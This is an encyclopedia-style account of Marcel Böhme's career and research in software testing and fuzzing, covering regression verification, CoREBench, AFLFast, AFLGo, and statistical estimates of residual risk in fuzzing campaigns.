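# Marcel Böhme: career and research in software security, from Dresden to Bochum

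## Studies in Dresden and a doctorate in Singapore, up to 2014

Marcel Böhme is a German computer scientist who leads the Software Security group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP) in Bochum. He works on fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs automatically, and on what a tester can conclude when fuzzing finds none. In his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2025), Böhme reports that industry runs his group's technology on hundreds of thousands of machines, where it finds security bugs in thousands of projects.

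### Testing, fuzzing and regression errors

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking whether it does what it should. A bug is a fault that makes the program crash, compute a wrong result or otherwise misbehave on at least one input. A bug that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability. A tester can almost never try every possible input, because even a program that reads just two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion of them.

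Fuzzing means running a program automatically on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Abhik Roychoudhury, who became Böhme's doctoral advisor, classifies fuzzers by how much information about the program's internals they use. In his account, a blackbox fuzzer mutates inputs at random. A greybox fuzzer adds light instrumentation when the program is compiled and uses the feedback to bias the random search. Whitebox fuzzing, or symbolic execution, analyses the code and solves equations to compute inputs that take a chosen path. Böhme's doctoral work relied on symbolic execution, and his work on greybox fuzzing came later, with AFLFast in 2016.

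Coverage, the usual measure of a set of tests, shows which parts of the code the tests have executed. Full coverage does not prove that the code is correct, because a line that works for one input can fail for another.

Böhme's doctorate was about regression errors, which are bugs that a change introduces into a program that worked before.

### Dresden and NXP

Böhme studied computer science at TU Dresden, specialising in software technology, with a minor in robotics and process automation. In 2009 he received his Diplom, a German degree equivalent to a combined bachelor's and master's. His advisor was Uwe Aßmann.

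Böhme spent more than four years of his studies working for companies. His longest job was at the chipmaker NXP Semiconductors in Dresden, 20 hours a week from November 2006 to November 2008. According to his 2015 CV, he worked there on a debugger that communicated with a device under test in real time, and on a generator that turned descriptions of chip components into code. From April to October 2007, two years before he began his doctorate in Singapore, he worked full-time for NXP there, automating tests in a distributed system.

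In the first half of 2009 he was a research assistant at TU Dresden. His Diplom thesis became part of *Generating Safe Template Languages*, a paper he wrote with Florian Heidenreich, Jendrik Johannes, Mirko Seifert and Christian Wende. A template is a text with gaps that a program fills in, often to produce source code. The paper appeared at GPCE 2009, a conference on programs that generate programs, and is the first entry on his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The second entry is from 2012, by which time he had changed subject.

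### The doctorate at NUS

Böhme began his doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS) in August 2009. Roychoudhury, whose group worked on program analysis and debugging, became his advisor in 2011. Singapore's Ministry of Education funded the research. Bruno Oliveira, a postdoctoral researcher in the group in 2012 and 2013, co-wrote both of Böhme's 2013 conference papers and a survey of regression testing. Böhme also helped teach the first run of a testing course that Roychoudhury had proposed, and won an NUS Research Achievement Award in 2013. He defended his thesis in July 2014, according to his old homepage, and moved to Andreas Zeller's group at Saarland University the same month.

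Böhme's doctoral thesis, *Automated Regression Testing and Verification of Complex Code Changes* (2014), starts from how fast software changes. By his count, programmers changed about 16,000 lines a day in the Linux kernel alone. His central claim is that a tester can check a complex change effectively only by accounting for how its parts interact. Even tests with high coverage that run every changed line can miss an error that occurs only when two changes interact.

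### Comparing two versions piece by piece

There were two established ways to check a change to a program. Regression testing runs the program on sample inputs and checks its behavior only on those inputs. Regression verification tries to prove that the new version behaves like the old one on every input. The old version serves as the specification, so the programmer does not have to write a formal one. But the proof can run for hours or exhaust the computer's memory, and stopping it early gives no usable result.

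In 2013, Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury presented *Partition-Based Regression Verification* at the software engineering conference ICSE. The paper proposed doing the proof in pieces. Its example is a program that reads a whole number i and outputs i if it is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The programmer wants the output for positive inputs to be one higher and adds a line that increases i by one, but the new line runs before the check.

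| Input | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| i below 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i equal to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| i above 0 | i | i + 1 |

The last row shows the intended change, and the middle row shows a regression on a single input. Two tests, −1 and 1, cover every path through both versions but miss the regression.

The method finds the middle row as follows:

1. It runs a random input through both versions and records what each one executed.
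2. It works out why the outputs agree or differ. Perhaps the input never reached the changed code, or reached it but the effect died out before the output, or the effect got through.
3. It turns that reason into a logical condition on the input, using symbolic execution. All inputs that satisfy the condition form a "differential partition": either both versions agree on every one of them, or they disagree on every one.
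4. It negates parts of the condition one at a time and passes the result to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Each solution is a new test input outside the partition it has just explored.
5. It puts these inputs in a queue, favouring those likely to expose a difference, and repeats.

If the first input is 5, the check succeeds in both versions, so the condition includes "i is above 0" for the old version and "i + 1 is above 0" for the new one. Negating the first part and keeping the second leaves only one whole number, 0, which is the missing test.

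If the method finishes, it has found every partition on which the versions differ. If it stops early, it still guarantees that no input can show a regression in the explored partitions where the versions agree, but it guarantees nothing about the other inputs. Not every difference is a regression, so a developer has to look at the test inputs from the partitions that differ and judge whether the new behaviour is wanted.

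Böhme and colleagues tested this on 83 versions of programs with between 20 and almost 5,000 lines. They compared it with their own reimplementation, in the same tool, of a technique that analyses only the new version. Their method exposed a regression in 48 percent more version pairs and took 63 percent less time. The clearest case is Tcas, a small program for avoiding aircraft collisions. Only the partition method found a difference for all 20 faulty versions; the others found one for 56 percent. Every technique finished analysing Tcas within the time limit, so more computing time would not have helped the others.

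A 2007 fix to Apache CLI, a library for handling command-line options, had introduced a new bug that took two months to be reported and twelve to fix. The partition method produced a test that exposed it in 88 seconds. However, the method was slower than its rivals at finding *any* difference between versions of this library, where the changes were larger and almost any input might reveal one. Böhme and his co-authors acknowledge that their experiments do not show the method scales to big programs. It also inherits the limits of symbolic execution and needs programs that always give the same output for the same input.

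Later in 2013, Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury directly addressed the claim about interacting changes in *Regression Tests to Expose Change Interaction Errors*. A change interaction error appears only if the program executes several changed statements in sequence. Their second technique graphs how control can pass from one change to the next and generates tests along the graph's paths. They motivated it with such errors that had survived in the well-tested code of GNU Coreutils, the basic file and text commands of Linux systems.

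### Seventy real regression errors

The standard collections of faulty programs, the Siemens Suite and SIR, could not show how typical such errors are, because developers had introduced nearly all of their bugs on purpose by making small changes to working programs. Böhme and Roychoudhury collected real bugs in *CoREBench*, which was presented at the testing conference ISSTA in 2014.

They searched the 1,000 most recent changes in each of four open-source projects (Make, Grep, Findutils and Coreutils) for messages with words such as "regression" or "broken". For each fix they obtained a test that failed before it and passed after it. Then they ran that test on earlier versions, using binary search to find the change that had introduced the error. This gave them 70 errors, each with its cause, its fix and a test.

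To compare errors, they defined the complexity of an error as that of its simplest correct fix. They measured a fix by drawing the changed blocks of code as a graph and computing E − N + 2P, where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of connected parts. The result is the number of independent paths a run can take through the changed code. A fix to one statement scores 1, and a fix to the `find` command that adds three nested conditions scores 4.

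Forty-two percent of the artificial errors had a complexity of 1, compared with 8 percent of the real ones. Fewer than 1 percent of the artificial errors scored above 10, compared with 30 percent of the real ones. Some difference was inevitable, since the people who planted the artificial bugs had instructions to change the programs only slightly. But researchers had been using those bugs to evaluate their tools, and a tool that locates or repairs one-line faults may be of little use on more complex ones.

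The averages deserve more caution than the percentages. The list on the National University of Singapore's *CoREBench* page includes two errors in Make with scores of 377 and 370, which raise the mean from about 11 to about 21.

Half of the errors remained for more than nine months, and the oldest for 8.5 years. Böhme and Roychoudhury found no significant link between an error's complexity and either how long it remained or the complexity of the change that introduced it. A small change can introduce an error that needs a large fix. Eleven of the 70 fixes removed the error but introduced new ones. Of the 59 errors whose cause they could classify, 22 were change interaction errors. These had a mean complexity of 20.1, compared with 9.9 for the rest, which is decent support for the thesis that interaction matters.

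All of this comes from four mature C projects, and the collection leaves out errors that no test could reproduce, such as some timing-related bugs. The measure also depends on the developer's fix being close to the simplest correct one. Other researchers, including Mike Papadakis and Mark Harman, generated a larger set of tests for the collection for a study they published in 2017.

### When random testing wins

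Symbolic execution chooses each test well, but computing that choice takes time, during which a random generator can run many tests. Since the 1980s, researchers had repeatedly found that random testing did almost as well as systematic techniques. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, presented at the FSE conference in 2014, Böhme and his NUS colleague Soumya Paul asked how much time a systematic technique can take per test before random testing becomes the better choice.

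Suppose, for illustration, that one class of inputs triggers a bug and makes up 1 percent of all inputs. Random testing then needs 100 tests on average to find the bug. A systematic technique splits the inputs into 50 classes, including the failing one, and tests each class once in random order. The failing class is equally likely to come up at any position, so this technique needs (1 + 50) / 2 = 25.5 tests on average. Random testing needs about 3.9 times as many tests (100 / 25.5), so it finds the bug sooner on average if a systematic test takes more than about 3.9 times as long as a random one.

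Böhme and Paul exclude this hunt for a single failing input from their own theory, since such a search may never end and its failure gives no confidence in the program. They study two other goals: to establish quickly that the program works on a given share of its inputs, and to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. Their model assumes the following:

- The program has a finite number of possible inputs, and the same input always gives the same result.
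- The inputs fall into classes. Either every input in a class reveals the same error or none reveals any, and nobody knows in advance which.
- Random testing draws from all inputs with equal probability, may hit the same class again, and pays one unit of time per test.
- The systematic technique picks an untried class at random each time, never repeats one, and pays a constant c units per test.
- Both can tell whether an output is correct.

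No real tool is as good as this systematic technique, because real tools can only approximate the classes, so they test some repeatedly and miss others. The model therefore overestimates how well systematic testing performs, which makes any result in favor of random testing stronger evidence.

With 100 classes of equal size and c = 2, the systematic technique advances at a steady rate. Random testing starts faster but slows down as more of its inputs fall in classes it has already covered. After 80 units of time, random testing has reached classes that hold 55 percent of the inputs, compared with 40 percent for the systematic technique. Both reach 80 percent after 160 units, and the systematic technique leads from then on.

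Böhme and Paul proved a limit on how long the systematic technique can take per test, for classes of any size. If it is to reach a share x of the inputs before random testing does, the ratio c of its time per test to that of random testing must stay below roughly 1 / (e·x·(1 − x)), where e is about 2.718 and x is above about 63 percent. For 90 percent the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. For 99 percent the limit rises to about 37, so more analysis per test is worthwhile when the tester wants to be more thorough.

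The 41 milliseconds is the upper limit across all programs, and the break-even point for a particular program may be lower. With many classes of equal size, random testing is more efficient at 90 percent once c exceeds about 2.6. In the journal version, *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) ran 24,000 simulations and found that the systematic technique may need to be much faster than the upper limit suggests. It can be slower when a few huge classes hold most of the inputs and many tiny ones hold the rest. They also designed a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches once the systematic technique promises more discoveries per unit of time. The hybrid performed about as well as the better of the two techniques, or better than both.

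For the second goal, the limit on symbolic execution's time per test depends on the program and the time available. Böhme and Paul give the example of a program with a million paths, where a random input has a one in 100 million chance of taking the rarest path. If a tester has an hour to exercise as many paths as possible and can run a random test every 10 milliseconds, symbolic execution is worth choosing only if it needs less than about one second per test.

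Böhme and Paul conclude that if analysis takes longer as programs get larger, there must be a program size beyond which random testing is generally more efficient. That size depends on how quickly a given tool's analysis time grows, which they did not measure. The first goal counts every input equally, which suits reliability better than security, because a program that works on 99.99 percent of its inputs is still open to an attacker who knows one of the inputs on which it fails.

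## Postdoctoral research in Saarbrücken and Singapore, 2014 to 2018

From July 2014 to June 2015, Böhme was a research fellow at Saarland University and CISPA, an IT security research centre in Saarbrücken. He worked with Andreas Zeller, a specialist in debugging, the work of finding out why a program fails and repairing it. According to Böhme's CV from that year, he helped organise the lecture course "Programming for Engineers", supervised students and gave talks on the efficiency of random testing in London, Darmstadt and Singapore. In the winter term he taught a seminar on automated debugging as a reading group. It won the vote for best seminar in computer science and came in the top three of the university's computer science courses.

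Böhme's first bachelor's student, Björn Mathis, developed a technique that detects how information flows through a program by mutating the program's input. The two published it with Zeller and others in 2017, after Böhme had left Saarbrücken.

### How professionals debug

The collaboration's larger product was an experiment with working programmers. Researchers had built many tools to locate, explain or repair bugs automatically, but it was unclear whether these tools had much to do with how practitioners work. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues sought evidence on this in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, presented at the ESEC/FSE conference in 2017. An earlier draft, *How Developers Diagnose and Repair Software Bugs*, also included a survey of 180 people.

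Twelve professionals in six countries took part, eleven of them developers and one a researcher. They worked on 27 real bugs in Find and Grep, two of the programs Böhme had already used for CoREBench. Each program has about 17,000 lines of code. For every bug, they received a simplified bug report and a failing test. They had to locate the fault, explain it and write a patch, and they filled in a questionnaire after each bug. The work took 29 working days in total, according to the poster *How Developers Debug Software*.

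The researchers combined the answers into a dataset, DbgBench, which gives the correct fault locations, diagnoses and patches for each bug. It also includes examples of incorrect patches that participants wrote despite their experience and having a failing test.

That matters for automated repair, where researchers often count a patch as a success if the program then passes its tests, even though a patch that passes may still be wrong. The DBGBench project page therefore recommends judging a machine-written patch against the participants' explanations of the bug. It also suggests using their debugging times as a baseline for measuring how much time a new tool saves developers. However, twelve people and two command-line programs are a small sample for such a baseline.

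### Back to Singapore

In July 2015 Böhme returned to NUS as a research fellow, later became a senior research fellow, and stayed until February 2018. He joined TSUNAMi (Trustworthy Systems from UN-trusted component Amalgamations), a research centre that Roychoudhury led from 2015 to 2020. Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the centre with $6.1 million, according to Roychoudhury's CV.

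Böhme's main co-author there was Van-Thuan Pham, a doctoral student of Roychoudhury's who finished in 2017 with a thesis on directing the search in fuzzing. Pham later followed Böhme to Monash University as a research fellow. In 2016 the three published a whitebox fuzzer that uses a model of the file format to transplant whole chunks of data into a test file, so that the program reaches code it runs only when such a chunk is present. Unlike that fuzzer, the techniques in their two best-known papers from these years do not use symbolic execution.

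### How a greybox fuzzer works

Both papers extend AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), Michal Zalewski's greybox fuzzer, which had already found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities. When AFL compiles a program, it adds a few instructions at each branch point. These count how often execution passes from one basic block, a stretch of code without branches, to another. AFL then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a seed from a queue. The user supplies the first seeds, or AFL starts from an empty file.
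2. It decides how many new inputs to generate from that seed. This number is the seed's "energy", and the rule that sets it is the power schedule.
3. It generates the inputs by flipping bits, doing simple arithmetic on values, inserting boundary values, and deleting or inserting blocks of data.
4. It runs the program on each input and saves any that cause a crash.
5. If an input causes a new transition between blocks, or a clearly different number of repetitions of a known one, AFL adds it to the queue. Two passes instead of one count as different, but 102 instead of 101 do not.

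AFL runs almost as fast as a blackbox fuzzer but, unlike one, can advance in small steps because it adds promising inputs to its queue.

### AFLFast: moving effort to rare paths

In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, presented at the security conference CCS in 2016, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury examined how the fuzzer AFL distributes its inputs across a program's paths. They ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a program file. Thirty percent of the paths AFL found received only one input, while 10 percent received between 1,000 and 100,000 each.

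Their explanation uses a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is a path through the program. The probability p of moving from path i to path j is the chance that mutating the seed for path i produces an input that takes path j. On average, the fuzzer needs to generate 1/p inputs from that seed to reach path j.

Most mutations break a file. In the paper's example of an image library, mutating a valid image might lead to the path that rejects invalid files 90 percent of the time, while mutating an already invalid image might lead there 99.999 percent of the time. Wherever the fuzzer starts, it soon drifts to the rejection path. AFL made this worse by giving a seed roughly the same high energy every time its turn came, often around 80,000 inputs, even if the seed was another invalid file.

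A toy program shows how many extra inputs this requires. It reads four characters, checks them one after another and crashes only on "bad!". Each mutation replaces one randomly chosen character with one of 256 possible values. The chance of getting the next character right is therefore 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024, so the four steps need about 4,096 inputs on average. A fuzzer that always generates 65,536 inputs per seed needs 262,144 for the same steps. Guessing all four characters at once would take about 4.3 billion inputs.

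Nobody knows p in advance for a real program. AFLFast, the extension of AFL that Böhme and his co-authors built, starts each seed with little energy and doubles it on every later turn. If a seed gets 1 input, then 2, then 4, it has had 1,023 after ten turns, which is about what one step in the toy program requires. AFLFast also reduces the energy of seeds on crowded paths. Its schedule is:

energy = min( (α / β) · 2^s / f, M )

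Here α is the energy AFL would have assigned, β is a constant above 1 that keeps the first turns short, s is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked the seed, f is the number of inputs that have taken the seed's path, and M is an upper limit. AFLFast also reorders the queue, giving priority to seeds that it has picked less often and that lie on rarer paths.

The mutations stay the same, so AFLFast should find nothing that AFL could not eventually find. The gain is in time.

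Böhme and colleagues tested this on six tools from GNU Binutils, a collection for working with program files. They started from an empty file and repeated each experiment at least eight times. After six hours, AFLFast had found roughly ten times as many "unique crashes" as AFL in one tool and a hundred times as many in nm. In a third tool, AFLFast found 30 and AFL found none. Neither fuzzer crashed the other three.

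They traced the crashes in nm to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which received CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AFLFast found six of them 3.8 to 14.1 times faster than AFL, and about seven times faster on average. AFL missed the other three in all eight 24-hour runs. An attacker could have used such flaws to build a program file that runs malicious code when an analyst inspects it.

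The vulnerability figures are better evidence than the crash counts, because AFL counts two crashes as different if they take sufficiently different paths, even when the same bug causes both. Böhme and his co-authors examined more than 1,200 unique crashes in nm to identify the nine vulnerabilities and three lesser bugs. They did this only for nm, so the sevenfold speed-up was shown only for that program.

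Some outside evidence came from Codejitsu, a team in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which was a US defence research agency's contest for automatic hacking systems. The team ran both fuzzers on the contest's 150 practice programs. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster than AFL on average, and it found seven errors that AFL missed but missed four that AFL found. Codejitsu built AFLFast into its system, which came second in the 2016 final by number of bugs found. The evaluation was not fully independent, because the team was collaborating with Böhme's group.

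Since version 2.33b, AFL itself has used the paper's "explore" schedule rather than the exponential schedule for which AFLFast is known. "Explore" gives each seed a constant but low energy. In the paper's comparison on nm, it found the most crashes early, but after 24 hours it was ahead of only AFL's old schedule, and the exponential schedule had found about 50 percent more crashes. AFL++, the community's successor to AFL, offers several of the power schedules.

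After AFL adopted some of AFLFast's improvement, AFLFast's original speed-up over AFL no longer held. In his 2025 CV, Böhme writes that AFLFast "used to outperform the state-of-the-art by an order of magnitude".

### AFLGo: steering towards chosen code

AFLFast is designed to reach as much of a program as possible. But testers often care about one place in it, such as the lines a programmer has just changed, a problem Böhme had also studied in his doctorate. Symbolic execution had been the usual way to reach a chosen line. In *Directed Greybox Fuzzing*, presented at CCS in 2017, Böhme, Pham and colleagues used a power schedule instead. Their tool, AFLGo, gives more energy to seeds that come closer to the target.

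Most of the distance calculation happens before fuzzing starts. AFLGo first counts how many function calls separate each function from the target functions. If there are several targets, it combines the distances so that a function near one target is ranked closer than a function halfway to all of them. A function one call from one target and three from another gets a distance of 0.75, while a function two calls from both gets 1. AFLGo uses these values and the layout of each function to assign a distance to every basic block. During fuzzing, it averages the distances of the blocks that an input executes and rescales the result to a number d between 0 for the closest seed so far and 1 for the farthest.

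Always favouring the closest seed would be a mistake, because the short route from it may be impossible for any input to take. AFLGo therefore borrows from simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The search explores freely while a "temperature" T is high and becomes greedier as T falls:

- T = 20^(−t/t_x), where t is the time elapsed and t_x is the time at which the user wants the search to become greedy.
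- p = (1 − d)(1 − T) + 0.5T.
- AFLGo multiplies the energy AFL would have assigned by 2^(10(p − 0.5)).

At the start, T is 1 and every seed keeps its normal energy. By time t_x, the closest seed gets about 27 times its normal energy and the farthest gets about 1/27. These factors approach limits of 32 and 1/32.

The paper's opening example is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. A change of about 500 lines introduced it into a library of nearly half a million lines, and it went unnoticed for two years. AFLGo exposed Heartbleed in 19 minutes on average over 30 runs when it was directed at that change. Katch, a leading tool for testing patches with symbolic execution, had not found it after 24 hours.

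The results were closer on Katch's own benchmark. AFLGo reached 223 changed blocks that the existing tests had missed and Katch reached 198, although Katch had four processor cores and AFLGo one. Only 139 blocks were reached by both tools, so together they reached 282. Combining the two approaches is more attractive than using either alone, because symbolic execution is good at satisfying difficult conditions and greybox fuzzing is good at trying many paths quickly. AFLGo also found 13 previously unreported bugs in these programs.

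Böhme and colleagues then added AFLGo to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and aimed it at recent changes in seven projects. It found 26 bugs in five of the projects. Several resulted from incomplete fixes, where a developer had repaired a reported bug for one input but other inputs could still trigger it. Across both experiments, AFLGo found 39 bugs, 17 of which received CVE numbers.

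Another use is reproducing a crash when the developer has only the stack trace, the list of function calls active when the program failed. AFLGo reproduced six of seven crashes from the benchmark of BugRedux, a symbolic tool built for this purpose, while BugRedux reproduced two.

None of this shows how much the steering itself contributes, since plain AFL might also have beaten the symbolic tools. The comparison with AFL on ten known vulnerabilities addresses that. These are six of them, with average times over 20 runs:

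| Vulnerability | AFL | AFLGo |
|---|---|---|
| LibPNG, CVE-2015-8540 | 4 min 34 s | 26 s |
| LibPNG, CVE-2011-2501 | 18 min | 6 min |
| LibPNG, CVE-2011-3328 | 3 h | 40 min |
| Binutils, CVE-2016-4492 | 16 min | 9 min |
| Binutils, CVE-2016-4490 | 59 s | 1 min 33 s |
| Binutils, CVE-2016-4491 | 5 h 46 min | 6 h 38 min |

AFLGo was faster on eight of the ten vulnerabilities, usually by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in Binutils and 3 to 11 in the image library LibPNG. On the two hardest, which both fuzzers missed in most runs, the difference was not statistically significant.

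Annealing is least convincing as an explanation for the largest speed-up. The experiment set t_x to seven hours, so by the paper's formula the closest seed gets only about 2 percent more energy than the farthest after 26 seconds, other things being equal. That difference can hardly make a search ten times faster. Annealing is a more convincing explanation for CVE-2011-3328, because after 40 minutes the closest seed gets more than five times as much energy as the farthest.

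Böhme announced AFLGo to AFL's users in August 2017. The following year, *Hawkeye*, a paper presenting another directed fuzzer, described AFLGo as the state of the art. *MC2 Rigorous and Efficient Directed Greybox Fuzzing*, a later paper on a rival tool, reports outperforming the leading directed greybox fuzzers of its time by up to 134 times on average.

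## Lecturer and senior lecturer at Monash University, 2018 to 2021

In March 2018 Böhme moved to Melbourne as a lecturer in Monash University's Faculty of Information Technology. He became a senior lecturer and stayed until he joined MPI-SP in September 2021. According to his CV, he is still an adjunct senior research fellow at Monash.

His first doctoral student, Anjana Perera, started at Monash in 2018 with Aldeida Aleti as main advisor, and worked on steering automatic test generation towards code likely to contain defects. Charaka Geethal, who started in 2019, was the first student with Böhme as main advisor. Their first paper together, written with Pham, presented a program repair tool that starts from a single failing test and consults a person during the repair. Danushka Liyanage started in 2020, with Chakkrit Tantithamthavorn as co-advisor, and studied how to estimate the progress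 of a fuzzing campaign.

In 2019, Böhme won two awards that came with research funding. The Australian Research Council's early-career fellowship (DECRA) provided 678,000 Australian dollars for the project "Fortifying Our Digital Economy: Advanced Automated Vulnerability Discovery". The Google Faculty Research Award provided 58,000 US dollars for work on reaching new code after a fuzzer stalls. Monash also gave him a Dean's Award for Research Excellence that year.

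In 2020 Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury published AFLNet, which extends greybox fuzzing to network protocols. A server's response to a message can depend on earlier messages, so AFLNet tries to cover the protocol's states as well as the server's code. Böhme also co-wrote *The Fuzzing Book* with Andreas Zeller, Rahul Gopinath, Gordon Fraser and Christian Holler. Readers can run the code in this online textbook.

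### Testing as species discovery

Most of Böhme's own work at Monash concerned what a tester can conclude from a fuzzing campaign. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes a meeting with a company whose blackbox fuzzer was part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or what risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

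There was a reasonable argument that nobody could do better. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points and draw conclusions about the rest because a physical structure behaves continuously. Software does not behave continuously, and in the early 1990s the computer scientist John Rushby argued that tests therefore give little basis for predicting how it will behave in untested cases.

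In *STADS* ("software testing and analysis as discovery of species"), Böhme (2018) used statistics from ecology that do not assume continuity. Ecologists cannot catch every insect in a rainforest, so they count the species in a sample and estimate how many they have missed. In STADS, each test input is a captured individual, and the behaviour it triggers is its species. A behaviour can be a path through the program, a covered branch, a crash or anything else a tool can recognise.

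The central hypothesis is that the rare behaviours a fuzzer has found carry information about those it has not found. If many behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The main tool is an estimator that The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces through Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine. I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the probability U that the next input will show a new behaviour:

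U ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs run so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If a fuzzer has run 1,000,000 inputs and seen 20 behaviours exactly once, the estimate is 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

The formula doesn't require knowing how many behaviours exist or how likely each one is. Suppose behaviour i has probability pᵢ on every input. The chance that it appears for the first time on the next input is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, because it must not have appeared on any of the n earlier inputs. The chance that it has appeared on exactly one of those n inputs is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. When both expressions are summed over all behaviours, the second sum divided by n almost exactly equals the first, because the exponents differ only by one.

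Related formulas also use f₂, the number of behaviours seen exactly twice, to estimate what further fuzzing would find. If f₂ is 10 in the example, the estimated number of undiscovered behaviours is f₁² / (2f₂) = 20. Another million inputs should then reveal about 13 of them and reduce the chance of a new behaviour on the next input to about 0.000007.

Böhme tested estimators of this kind by running AFL on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. He found that they had reasonably low bias and high precision, and that both improved as the campaigns went on. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* explains why predictions far ahead are harder to trust. A program may contain a group of very rare bugs that does not show up in the data until the campaign has run long enough, and any long-range forecast made before then can be badly wrong.

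### From new behaviour to residual risk

A tester who has found no errors wants to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals one. Böhme counts any input that exposes an error as showing a behaviour of its own, so if the campaign has found no errors, an input that exposes one must show a new behaviour. The chance of finding an error therefore cannot exceed the chance of finding a new behaviour, and the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the residual risk. In the example, the estimated residual risk is at most 0.00002.

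That number applies to a single input, and fuzzers run a great many. At 10,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer would find an error with a probability of 0.00002 in five seconds on average. The STADS paper gives the example of a client who demands a bound of 0.00000001. The same fuzzer would find even an error that rare in less than three hours on average. The true risk may be far below the bound, but an attacker who runs many inputs can still find errors that are unlikely to appear on any one of them.

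### Fuzzers that adapt

The derivation above assumes that the probability of each behaviour stays the same throughout the campaign. This holds for a blackbox fuzzer that picks its inputs the same way from start to finish. A greybox fuzzer keeps adding seeds, so the probabilities change as it runs.

The toy program from the AFLFast paper, which crashes only on "bad!", shows the difficulty. The fuzzer changes one character of a seed at a time, so while every seed has at least two wrong characters, the next input has no chance of revealing the bug. Once the fuzzer has saved "bad?" and mutates that seed, the chance is 1 in 1,024. No count of past inputs would have shown how close the fuzzer was getting.

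Böhme had listed this "adaptive bias" as an open problem in 2018, although his experiments with AFL suggested that the estimators could handle it. But in 2021, Böhme, Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz of the software company ConsenSys reported in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk falls to the permitted level may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level.

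One likely cause is that each discovery becomes a seed, and many mutations of that seed repeat its behaviour. The behaviour soon stops counting as "seen exactly once", which lowers f₁ even though plenty may remain to be found. The 2021 paper analysed the bias mathematically and proposed two new classes of estimators to deal with it.

The problem also became part of Liyanage's doctorate. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues studied how well one can predict the rate at which a campaign will later cover new code. A tester could then plan to stop when the rate falls below, say, ten new branches per 15 minutes.

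### Attackers who do not fuzz

The estimate describes the inputs that this fuzzer would generate next. An attacker can choose inputs in another way, for example by reading the code and building one by hand, and may easily find a bug that the fuzzer would hit once in a trillion inputs.

Böhme answered in the 2018 roadmap by limiting the claim. The estimate gives the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, provided the attacker has neither a more efficient fuzzer nor more resources than the tester. It covers only bugs that the fuzzer can reach and recognise. For example, it does not cover a flaw in an Android app that appears only when the battery is low if the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery. It also does not cover an attack that succeeds without a crash or any other sign the testing tool can detect. As future work, he suggested combining estimates from fuzzers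 that explore different parts of the input space.

This is a fair reply, but most of the objection still holds, because the guarantee only covers attackers who repeat the tester's work, and serious attackers do more than that. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how a security researcher auditing GStreamer, a multimedia framework used on Linux desktops, found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024, although Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing the project for years. The residual risk for those fuzzing campaigns could have been low even with all 29 vulnerabilities present.

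### The exponential cost of new bugs

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked how much a tester worried about stronger attackers would gain by using more machines. Their answer depends on whether the extra machines are meant to find the same bugs faster or to find new ones. Brandon Falk worked at the company Gamozo Labs, and the two presented the paper at the ESEC/FSE conference.

Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. But each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. If one more bug takes twice as many machines, two more take four times as many and ten more take about a thousand times as many.

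For example, a program might have four bugs that random inputs trigger with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Finding the third takes about 100,000 inputs on average, which ten machines can run in a tenth of the time one machine needs. But finding the fourth takes about a million inputs, so ten machines take as long to find it as one machine takes to find the third. The number of inputs needed grows this way when each remaining bug is rarer than the last by a similar factor.

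The data came from more than four years of processor time:

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 4 days (90 for one program) | 10 |

LibFuzzer is a greybox fuzzer developed at Google. In the test suite, where each program contains a known vulnerability, each doubling of the number of machines added almost exactly the same number of vulnerabilities found. The same held for newly covered code in the OSS-Fuzz programs. The returns were even worse in some of the AFL experiments. For the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

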